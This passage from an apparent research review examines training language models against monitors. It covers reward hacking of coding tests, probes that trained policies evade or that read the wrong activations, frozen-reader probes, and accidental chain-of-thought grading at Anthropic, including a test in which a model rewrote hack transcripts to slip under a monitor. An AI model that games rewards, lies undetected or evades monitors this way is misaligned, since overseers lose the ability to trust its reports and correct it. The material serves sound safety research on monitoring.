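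GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this effect. Suppose a policy writes 16 programs for one problem and exactly one is a hack. If three of the others are correct and twelve fail, the hack's reward is 1.73 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight are correct and seven fail, it is only 0.88 above. So the first hacks get about half as much reinforcement on the easier problem, where they also compete with more correct programs.

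Easier problems also help a monitor. Under the 90% random-error monitor, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average when the model solves 20% of problems, the same as a hack, and 1.67 when it solves 49%. Unlike a heavier penalty, easier problems widen the gap between the rewards for honest attempts and hacks without giving the policy more reason to lower the monitor's score. Rewarding programs for each test they passed, instead of only for passing all of them, had no clear benefit.

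### Improved designs in the other environments

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched the probes from penalties to screening and used a more capable judge. The changes in hacking below are relative to training without a monitor.

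| Environment | Monitor | Effect of the original design | Change in hacking with the improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4% |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2% |
| Biographies | Probe | None | −9% |
| Biographies | Judge | None | −86.2% |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this despite being a poor classifier, with an AUROC of 0.65. Its new threshold raised the share of hacks it caught in tests from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of honest responses it flagged from 10% to 48%. The policy therefore lost many good examples, though its performance fell by only 1.2%. The judge caused no measurable drop in performance.

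The biography probe was much less successful, catching 68% of hacks in the data used to prepare it but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking spread. In this environment, both screening and the easier prompts made the probe's results slightly worse. The judge needed both the lower threshold and the more capable model.

In an earlier version of their abstract, Wong and colleagues said that the improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the later version, they say only that some of the designs returned it to the level before training. They also emphasise that no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance. For example, when the biography judge was used, the average share of supported claims rose from 23% before training to 32%, but a model trained without the loophole reached 49%.

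## What a low monitor score shows after training

Wong and colleagues knew each loophole, so they could count the hacks directly. A developer who doesn't know the loophole may have little evidence besides the monitor's score. Zhou and Tao tested how much such a developer can infer about a policy's behaviour from a low score.

### Three monitors that passed the same check

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each short programming problem had one visible test and two hidden ones. Each run lasted 120 steps, and the policy then wrote 128 responses for the final measurements.

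One of the three monitors was a probe. The other two used the chain of thought to estimate how early the policy settled on its final answer, on the assumption that a hard-coded answer takes no working out. Both cut the reasoning off partway and had a frozen copy of the policy answer immediately, four times. The score for each cut was the share of these four answers that matched the policy's final answer, so three matches gave 0.75. The first monitor, Self-Commitment Latency (SCL), took a weighted average over five cuts, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning. The second, Cut, used a single cut at 25% and needed about a fifth of the computation.

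Before using the monitors in training, Zhou and Tao checked them on the 256 stored responses, half of them hacks and half programs that passed the hidden tests. To qualify, a monitor needed an AUROC of at least 0.65 and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.5. The probe scored 0.775, SCL 0.751 and Cut 0.732. These estimates are imprecise (the interval for Cut runs from 0.63 to 0.85), but the average scores looked informative, with SCL averaging 0.93 on hacks and 0.56 on the other programs. From these averages, a developer who later saw scores near zero would conclude that hacks had become rare.

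### The same score with and without hacking

Zhou and Tao trained three policies against each monitor. Only the random seed differed between the three, and it changed the starting values of the trained weights and the sampling of responses, but not the order of the problems. All six policies trained against a text-based monitor finished with a median score of exactly zero. Their behaviour varied enormously:

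| Monitor in training | Seed | Median score | Passed the visible test only | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

Responses that passed only the visible test counted as hacks, and the hacking rate ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. With the monitor and all other settings fixed, changing the random seed could make the difference between a policy that hacked occasionally and one that hacked almost always. Some policies scored low on the monitor but still hacked.

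The medians also limit what share of the zero-scoring responses could be hacks. At least 65 of each policy's 128 responses scored zero. With SCL and seed 1, only eight responses weren't hacks, so hacks made up at least 87% of the zero-scoring responses. They made up at most 31% with SCL and seed 0, which produced only 20 hacks.

Average scores were no better as a guide. SCL's three policies all averaged between 0.014 and 0.019. Under Cut, the policy that hacked almost constantly had the lowest average, 0.020, while the two that hacked much less averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

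Worse programming alone doesn't seem to explain why some policies hacked less, although those policies failed the visible test about half the time. Among their responses that passed it, 70–79% also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% for the other three policies. Zhou and Tao also read 90 of the failures and judged that 88 were genuine attempts with mistakes.

The hacking rate for SCL with seed 2 is less certain than the others. Only 27 of its 113 apparent hacks were hard-coded answers to the visible test. The other 86 are unexplained, and some could be genuine attempts with bugs. The main result doesn't depend on this run, because nearly all the apparent hacks under SCL with seed 1 and Cut with seed 0 were hard-coded.

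The study also doesn't show that the three better policies were under control. All six started out similarly, and the other three began hacking heavily at steps 40, 54 and 96. If training had stopped at step 90, the last of those three would have looked like one of the better runs, so some of the better runs might have changed if training had continued past step 120. Even runs with the same seed can end differently. Zhou and Tao discarded and repeated an earlier run of Cut with seed 0, which had ended with a policy that passed no tests.

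The way the penalty works partly explains the zeros. A response loses reward only if its score is above the average for the eight responses to the same prompt. This favours lower scores however low they already are, and no response is penalised if all eight have the same score. Zhou and Tao therefore accept that a score near zero was easy to reach in their set-up. A penalty with a fixed target might behave differently. The penalty doesn't explain why policies with such different rates of hacking had the same zero score, which is the part of the result that matters for other monitors.

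The training conditions also favoured hacking. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the value Wong and colleagues used. The study covers one model and essentially one type of exploit, which is available from the start of the reasoning. Three seeds per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur with the same score, but too few to estimate how often each does.

### The probe that read the wrong position

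Training with the probe produced three policies that hacked at rates of 95.3%, 96.1% and 96.9%. The probe's score was about one in a billion throughout, including at the first recorded step, before the policies could have learned anything. The low score therefore isn't evidence that they learned to evade the probe.

The cause was a fault in the set-up. In the offline check, the probe read the model's activations at the end of the code. During training, the software first added a short exchange in which the model confirmed that it had answered truthfully, and the probe read the activations at the end of that exchange. Zhou and Tao had never validated the probe at that position, where it gave nearly the same score to everything.

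A constant score has no effect on training, because GRPO cancels a penalty that is the same for every response. The probe could also influence training through its gradient, but this was just as ineffective. A logistic probe's output *q* changes at a rate proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is about one in a billion when *q* itself is about one in a billion. These runs were therefore close to runs without any monitor, and they don't show whether a working probe would have controlled the hacking.

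A developer could catch this kind of fault with little effort by running the monitor on known hacks, using the exact software that training will use. When Zhou and Tao moved the probe back to the end of the code, the probe gave the same three policies average scores between 0.58 and 0.68.

If the probe runs count as unmonitored, all four runs without a working monitor ended in heavy hacking, compared with three of the six runs with a text-based monitor. The text-based monitors may have helped, but if they made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would still occur by chance about one time in six.

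### What a clean reading is worth

The value of a clean reading (a response that the monitor doesn't flag) depends on how common hacking is as well as on the monitor. If a share *h* of responses are hacks, and the monitor has true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(hack | clean) = *h*(1 − *t*) / [*h*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose that before training, 10% of responses are hacks, and the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest responses. Of 1,000 responses, 100 are hacks, and the monitor misses 10 of them. Of the 900 honest responses, 855 are unflagged. An unflagged response therefore has a 10/865 chance, or about 1.2%, of being a hack.

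Now suppose that training against the monitor leaves a policy that hacks 50% of the time, and that the monitor catches only 30% of its hacks. Of 1,000 responses, 350 are hacks that escape and 475 are clean honest ones, so the chance is 350/825, or about 42%. Neither change would have done this much damage alone:

| Share of responses that are hacks | Share of hacks caught | Chance that a clean response is a hack |
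|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% |

The developer might not notice anything wrong. The monitor flagged 13.5% of responses before training and flags 17.5% afterwards, a small rise for a fivefold increase in hacking. The developer could try to correct for the monitor's errors by subtracting the false positive rate from the flag rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. With the detection rate from before training, 90%, this gives (17.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 15% hacking. With the rate after training, 30%, it gives (17.5 − 5)/(30 − 5), which is the correct 50%. The correction therefore needs error rates that describe the trained policy.

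Medicine has the same problem in a milder form. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) advises clinicians to treat a test's true positive rate as stable for practical purposes, and to be less reassured by a negative result as a disease becomes more common. This matches the second row of the table, where only the amount of hacking has changed.

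Others consider this too optimistic even for ordinary diseases. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that error rates vary between groups of patients because some groups contain more borderline cases. In its hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection catches 97% of cases in a study of hospital patients but only 72% in the general population, and its false positive rate rises from 3% to 8%. If 10% of patients are infected, a patient who tests negative has a 0.3% chance of infection by the hospital figures and a 3.3% chance by the general population figures. The paper recommends evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it.

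For a monitor, that population is the trained policy's responses. Unlike the simulated monitors that Wong and colleagues used, a real monitor can have different error rates on those responses than it had before training, and the policy can adapt to the test in a way that an infection can't.

An offline check measures what Perdomo and colleagues call "decoupled" performative risk, which is the average loss of one model on the data that a different model brings about. Zhou and Tao's check did this by testing the monitors on responses from an unmonitored run. But the developer needs to know the monitor's errors on the responses that training against it produces, and those responses don't exist until the training has happened.

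### Measuring again with an independent check

The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again after training, with a check whose results were never used in the reward. For code, this can be a set of hidden tests. The tests should be run on unflagged responses as well as flagged ones, because the hacks that the monitor misses are all among the unflagged ones.

A small check can detect a serious failure. In the invented example, 20 responses that the monitor rated clean would contain about eight hacks if the monitor had failed, and most likely none if it still worked as before. Estimating error rates precisely takes more data. With 128 responses, half of them hacks, a measured detection rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

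Hidden tests also misclassify some programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave commercial coding agents hard programming problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote six programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The researchers judged that two of these were legitimate attempts, one was a reward hack and three were partial solutions that didn't solve the general problem. Three other partial solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones.

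A judge based on GPT-5 did better in that study, with one false alarm and no known misses on the same kind of problem. But Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking and didn't train any agent against the judge, so its accuracy is best compared with that of Zhou and Tao's monitors before training. Zhou and Tao used only two hidden tests per problem, so their labels must also contain some errors, though hardly enough to explain the difference between 9% and 94% hacking. Both studies had people read a sample of the responses, which is a reasonable way to find out how far to trust the tests.

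The policy must also have no access to the check. In the 38 tasks of *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an AI agent can read, and sometimes edit, one scorer in its workspace. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the result on data that the agent can't access.

Even an independent behavioural check has to include tasks on which hacking would be rewarded. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to reward hack on a large scale but appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader.

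A second monitor may not be able to replace the behavioural check. Zhou and Tao applied their probe, at its original position, to the final responses from all ten runs. They scored each response twice, once from the activations of the policy that wrote it and once from those of the model from the unmonitored run. They conclude that the average scores overlap between runs with a lot of hacking and runs with less. Their figures support this for the policies' own activations, where one policy that hacked heavily averaged 0.25 and one that hacked much less averaged 0.54.

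With the unmonitored model's activations, however, the averages don't overlap. The three policies with less hacking scored between 0.10 and 0.25, and the seven others between 0.32 and 0.75. The gap is small, and nobody could have known where to put the threshold without first running the hidden tests. Still, the separation suggests that a probe may keep some of its value if it scores the text using activations from a model that training hasn't changed.

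## Experiments in which a probe remained useful

Zhou and Tao's probe separated the heavy hackers from the rest only when it read the activations of a model that training hadn't changed. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the same arrangement in a training method meant to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They report a 58% fall in hallucinations in Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B-IT. All seven work at Goodfire, a company that develops such methods and so has an interest in good results, but they published their figures for each run, which makes the 58% easy to break down.

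### How a frozen reader supplies the reward

The policy writes long factual answers to questions about subjects like law, medicine and history. One probe marks each checkable claim (an answer has about 64), and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. If the estimate is 0.7 or more, the policy gets the claim back in a separate prompt and has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes grade the reply, one by predicting whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one, and the other by predicting whether a retraction withdraws the right thing. These predictions determine the reward, except that vague or illegible replies get zero or a slightly negative reward.

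The researchers got the labels for all four probes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which checked claims and replies with web search. They estimate that using Gemini itself as the reward would have cost at least $344,000 over 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

During training, the software passes the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes read the copy's activations. The score therefore depends only on the text. If the probes read the policy's own activations, a change in the policy's weights could improve the score even if the text stayed exactly the same. Wong and colleagues measured such a drift, in which identical text scored lower after training, but that drift would not improve the score here.

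Freezing the reader blocks one of the two ways to evade it, but the policy can still change *x*. Text that the frozen reader misjudges earns undeserved reward, as undetected lies did with Cundy and Gleave's detector, which was also a frozen reader.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen probe to train a model that writes practice problems for a second model, the solver. The probe predicted whether a problem would be hard but not impossible for the solver. Measured by actual attempts, the share of suitable coding problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a three-billion-parameter solver. However, training against a single probe also narrowed the problems towards one topic. Rewarding each problem by the lowest score from several probes reduced the narrowing and kept most of the gain.

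### Where the 58% comes from

The figures below are averages over three seeds, with the probes choosing the best of 32 replies for each flagged claim.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, with no corrections in its answers | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
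| After counting the claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10% is a change in the model's ordinary answers. The 35% arises because the policy makes fewer false claims after reading its own corrections and retractions earlier in the answer. The total fall is already about 31% when the untrained model writes the corrections and the same probes choose the claims. The trained policy reaches about 57% with a single reply per claim, so training added roughly 26 percentage points.

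The last 13% is a net figure. The corrections resolve about 3.1 false claims per answer, but the policy also corrects or retracts about 0.9 true claims that the detection probe flagged by mistake. The model stood by 29–44% of such claims before training and almost none afterwards, probably because it was rewarded only for corrections and retractions. The reward probes couldn't have discouraged this, because they were trained only on claims that really were false.

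The best evidence against evasion comes from Gemini's grades. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the policy resolved 17% before training and 52% after, with one reply per claim. If the policy had mainly learned to write replies that fooled the reward probes, Gemini's grades shouldn't have risen like this. Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so its mistakes could have affected both the probes and the grades, but the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. They also found that the policy wasn't just saying less, since its ordinary answers still had about 63 claims each.

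Two alternatives to using probes in the reward did worse. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained against the model's own written judgements, and the policy hallucinated more. In one run, they fine-tuned on the data they had used to build the reward probes, without any probe in the reward, and hallucinations fell by a total of 39%.

### Whether the probes stayed accurate

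The two probes that detect false claims determined which claims the policy had to revisit, but the reward didn't include their scores, so they are close to a held-out monitor. After training, they read the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's. In answers without inserted corrections, they caught 61% of false claims, compared with 62% for the untrained model, and about 88% of their flags were correct, compared with about 90% before training. With corrections inserted, the share they caught fell more, from 62% to 56%, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

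The evidence about the reward probes is less direct. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 replies, which resolved about 55% of the caught claims whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained policy. Training had apparently done little damage to the activations that the probes rely on, but this doesn't establish that the probes were still as good at ranking replies. Choosing among 32 replies raised the share of resolved claims from 17% to 31% before training, but only from 52% to 55% afterwards. Perhaps the trained policy's replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, or perhaps the probes had become worse at telling them apart. An AUROC for the trained policy's replies would help to settle this.

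### Training against toxicity probes

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used a much smaller model, a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. The model replied to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier classified its replies as toxic or non-toxic. The probes were logistic regressions on the average activations of one layer, each trained on 500 examples.

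The researchers used these probes in two ways. For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each comment before training. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest score became the rejected one. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example text, they trained the model on toxic comments and added a penalty whose gradient passed through the probe. They then measured, on the trained model, the probes used in training, others held out from it, and new ones fitted afterwards.

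| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

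The untrained model gave toxic replies 22–23% of the time, so DPO reduced toxicity and left the probes accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO has to keep the features that distinguish good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored only the untrained model's replies, before training began, as a frozen reader would, so changing the trained model's activations could not improve those scores.

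SFT put direct pressure on the activations. With the penalty, the single training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. The model seems to have mildly evaded the training probe, and retraining seems to have fully restored detection. The penalty prevented only three toxic replies in 100, well within chance, so these runs provide little evidence about a probe strong enough to change behaviour.

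A probe's old threshold can also stop working even when its AUROC stays high. Wehner and Fritz think SFT lowered the probe's scores overall while mostly keeping their order. Suppose two toxic replies score 0.9 and 0.7, two harmless ones 0.4 and 0.2, and training halves all four scores. The AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 now catches neither toxic reply. The developer has to set a new threshold, which requires fresh labels.

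Using ten probes instead of one made little practical difference. In the DPO runs, it raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 but did not lower toxicity, and in the SFT runs it had no clear benefit. Every result comes from a single seed. The lowest AUROC in the table, 0.770, comes from a run trained without a probe, so either the measurements are noisy or ordinary training on text can make toxicity harder to probe.

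### Refitting the probe during training

A developer can also refit the probe while training continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, compared this with leaving the probe fixed. In both cases, the probe read the policy's own activations, and the researchers backpropagated through the probe to update the policy. For harmful requests, they used a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse and a Llama model that no longer refused.

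With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Refitting the probe after every update reduced harmful compliance substantially, although the models rarely refused. They tended to change the subject or write something useless, and sometimes they produced broken text. The same method raised a reasoning model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its answers were coherent.

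In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Nanda, 2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda worried that this kind of refitting might eventually produce models whose representations no probe could read, whereas after training against a fixed probe a developer could probably fit a new one. So far the results are better than he feared. New linear probes on the trained models had AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. However, this comparison used stored examples that the trained models hadn't written. It shows that the models still represent harmfulness when they read it, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers they write. Nanda's prediction was also about the long-term outcome, and a longer run could still prove him right.

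### Differences between the experiments

| Experiment | Whose activations the probe read | Did the rest of training favour the behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Frozen copy | No | Hallucination fell |
| Toxicity, DPO | Untrained model | No | Toxicity fell |
| Toxicity, SFT | Policy | Yes | Toxicity rose almost as much as without the probe |
| Harmful requests, fixed probe | Policy | No | Compliance continued, and the penalty fell to zero |
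| Harmful requests, refitted probe | Policy | No | Compliance fell |
| Lying, GRPO with weak detectors | Original model | Yes | Most answers were undetected lies |

In the lying experiment, the reader was frozen, but an undetected lie earned more than the truth, and the model still evaded detection. In the fixed-probe experiment, nothing in the reward favoured harmful answers, but evasion still occurred. The hallucination experiment had both a frozen reader and a reward that didn't favour hallucination. Nobody has yet varied these two conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed to keeping the probe useful.

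Nanda gives a plausible explanation of why the reward matters. Training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. Retracting a doubtful claim is easy, and much easier than solving a hard programming problem instead of hacking its tests. After 60 steps, Prasad and colleagues' policy was correctly retracting about half of the false claims the probes had caught, but fixing only 3% of them.

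It is harder to compare how strongly each experiment optimised against its probe. The hallucination run graded nearly 12 million replies, more than a hundred times as many as one of Wong and colleagues' runs, so its success isn't just the result of a short test. But the policy stayed close to the original model, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token in ordinary answers. The rate of successful corrections was also still rising when training stopped, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might lead to evasion.

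Nanda is less concerned about using a probe only as part of the reward than about training the policy on the probe's gradient. A commenter on his post expects using it in the reward to be worse, because training on the gradient may defeat only that one probe, while reinforcement learning may teach the policy to avoid many.

### Why deception may be different

A developer can label hallucinations and toxicity by reading the trained policy's text and checking its facts, then measure the probe again and refit it if necessary. Deception is harder to label because it also depends on what the model believes, which the text may not reveal. The honesty test in the refitting study addresses this by comparing what the model says it believes with what it says under pressure. The improved scores on this test are encouraging, but a model that gave the same false answer both times would pass.

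False claims earned the policy no reward in the hallucination experiment, but deception can be rewarded in other settings. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models against deception probes in a coding environment where reward hacking develops naturally, and evasion appeared. According to a summary on FAR.AI's page about Mohammad Taufeeque, strong enough KL regularisation, combined with the detector's penalty, can suppress it.

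A frozen reader may also miss a deceptive aim that a policy acquires during training. The frozen reader works for hallucination because the original model already represents some doubt about the claim. A new deceptive aim, however, may be present in the policy's activations but absent from those of the frozen copy, which receives only the finished text. To look for it, a developer would have to read the policy's own activations, which training can change.

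## Chain of thought in frontier models

A new deceptive aim might also show in the policy's chain of thought, which a person or a judge can read without a probe. Training can change that text too. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring, but both have accidentally let it affect rewards.

### Why unrewarded reasoning can be informative

Training pushes a model's answers to look good, because the reward depends on them. If a developer asks an ordinary chat model to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure, since it is part of the answer. Reasoning models, by contrast, learn to work through a problem at length first, and in the simplest case the reward depends only on the answer that follows. Korbak and colleagues compare this reasoning to activations, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer.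 A plan to cheat would lower the reward if it appeared in the answer, but not if it appeared only in the reasoning.

This explains why a model could safely write down such a plan. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it would, which they call necessity and propensity.

Nearly all frontier models use a network design called the Transformer, which limits how many steps of computation they can carry out in sequence without writing anything down. A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most 100 layer-steps in sequence before it writes its next token, however long the prompt is. To carry out more, it has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom of the stack. Over 50 tokens it could carry out up to 5,000 steps in sequence, but information can get from the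 top of the stack back to the bottom only through the text.

When a task is hard enough, a model must write out some of its reasoning in the chain of thought. People can usually understand this reasoning because models first learn to write from human text and tend to keep using words with their normal meanings.

Propensity is a model's habit of writing out reasoning that it could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of models' openness about exploiting flaws comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because a model can lose the habit without getting worse at its task, but it would start to fail if it stopped writing out reasoning that it needs to write out. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), the nonprofit Redwood Research expects that training on the chain of thought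 (CoT) mostly affects propensity.

A monitor may find nothing even when a model needs a chain of thought to do the task. The model might write down only the harmless-looking part of its reasoning, and some serious harms may not take much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against treating a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety when the task didn't require one.

### Evidence that models need the text

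In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how readable models' reasoning is when they need it to solve a problem. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning behind five reasoning models' correct answers to very hard questions, from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. All five models averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. When the researchers garbled good reasoning or deleted parts of it, the grades fell as they should.

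These results are encouraging for 2025 models under ordinary conditions. They are weaker evidence about intent, since a chain of thought can contain every step of a solution and still omit why the model chose that solution. Emmons and colleagues recommend the test as a routine check before deployment, and also recommend separate tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

Anthropic relied on a similar distinction in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text is complete, but it expects that if a topic is missing from the text, the model isn't doing long sequential reasoning about it. In one test, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry hidden information. Mythos Preview appears to benefit slightly from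 meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. Filler gives the network more computation, but almost all of it has to happen in parallel, which limits what the model can work out without writing it down.

### How a held-out monitor still shapes the model

Korbak and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and others when they warn about training directly on reasoning text. Misbehaviour can continue after such training without appearing in the text. Training on outputs alone can also change what the reasoning reveals, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026).

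The second effect is possible because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. An update that makes answers sound more innocent may do the same to the reasoning, even if no grader ever reads it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this matters more than the accidents at Anthropic. He guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering.

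Human raters who see a model's reasoning can also create indirect training pressure on it. If two answers are equally good but one comes with unpleasant reasoning, raters may prefer the other. A reward model trained on their choices never sees the reasoning, but it can learn to favour features of answers that tend to accompany pleasant reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing the chain of thought to users, partly because of a similar risk. Users could report problems, but their complaints might push developers to train the text to look safe.

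Repairing flawed training environments can also weaken a monitor, though more slowly, even if nothing within a single run rewards evasion. Suppose a policy exploits flaws in 100 environments and writes out its plan in 80 of them. The monitor flags those 80, and the developer repairs them before training the next model. That model can exploit only the remaining 20 flaws, for which the previous policy didn't write out a plan. If the new policy behaves the same way, hacking falls by 80%, but the monitor's true positive rate falls from 80% to zero. The repairs are still worthwhile, but the developer can't use the absence of flags in the next run to show that no flaws remain.

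Both companies do use what they find in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations and improve the model's alignment before restoring access.

Anthropic tries to limit the damage by separating three sets of data. Its monitors and audits serve as the final test. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it, test fixes on that evaluation, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added environments that penalise behaviour such as escalating the model's own access. These environments give no reward for completing a task, so the model has nothing to gain from a more covert version of the same behaviour. This avoids the incentive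 in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where the model was rewarded for undetected lies.

An improvement can still be hard to interpret. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that "biased reasoning" had become less common across its production models and suggested that updated training environments were responsible. The models may reason better, or they may have become less likely to write the biased parts down. A count based on reasoning text would fall in either case. Anthropic found no single root cause for the incidents, and its audits before release hadn't shown how severe the problem was.

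### Anthropic's practice and its mistakes

Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought or activations. It has also tested how easily a model could evade its monitor for reinforcement learning. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for staff to treat them as a severe issue. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. One attempt lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When Mythos Preview received feedback from the monitor and could make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

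Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The result is also a good reason not to start, since a training run would allow far more than 50 attempts.

The April report lists two exceptions to the policy. First, Anthropic selected some older transcripts for supervised fine-tuning using filters that had access to the chain of thought. Second, an error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, so the reasoning could have influenced their scores. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

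By August, Anthropic had found more leaks and revised its estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the new figures for the share of episodes that exposed reasoning and that Anthropic then trained on:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

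The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimate leaves out episodes that Anthropic discarded. But the list of affected models is longer, and Mowshowitz treats the figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report concludes that the exposure substantially damaged the model's monitorability, based on results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in other respects.

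The table does not establish that more exposure leads to less monitorability. Mythos Preview, which had the most exposure, was also a large jump in capability over Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may be better at keeping a secret even without that exposure. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would have to train Mythos Preview again without the leak.

Preventing the leak would have taken much less effort. Redwood Research suggests having someone inspect 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 look clean is about 1 in 4,000. The method works badly for small leaks because 100 examples are unlikely to include an affected one. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and this check would catch a leak of that size at most 1% of the time. To find small leaks, a developer could alter the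 reasoning in many stored transcripts, leave everything else the same, and check automatically whether the reward changes.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

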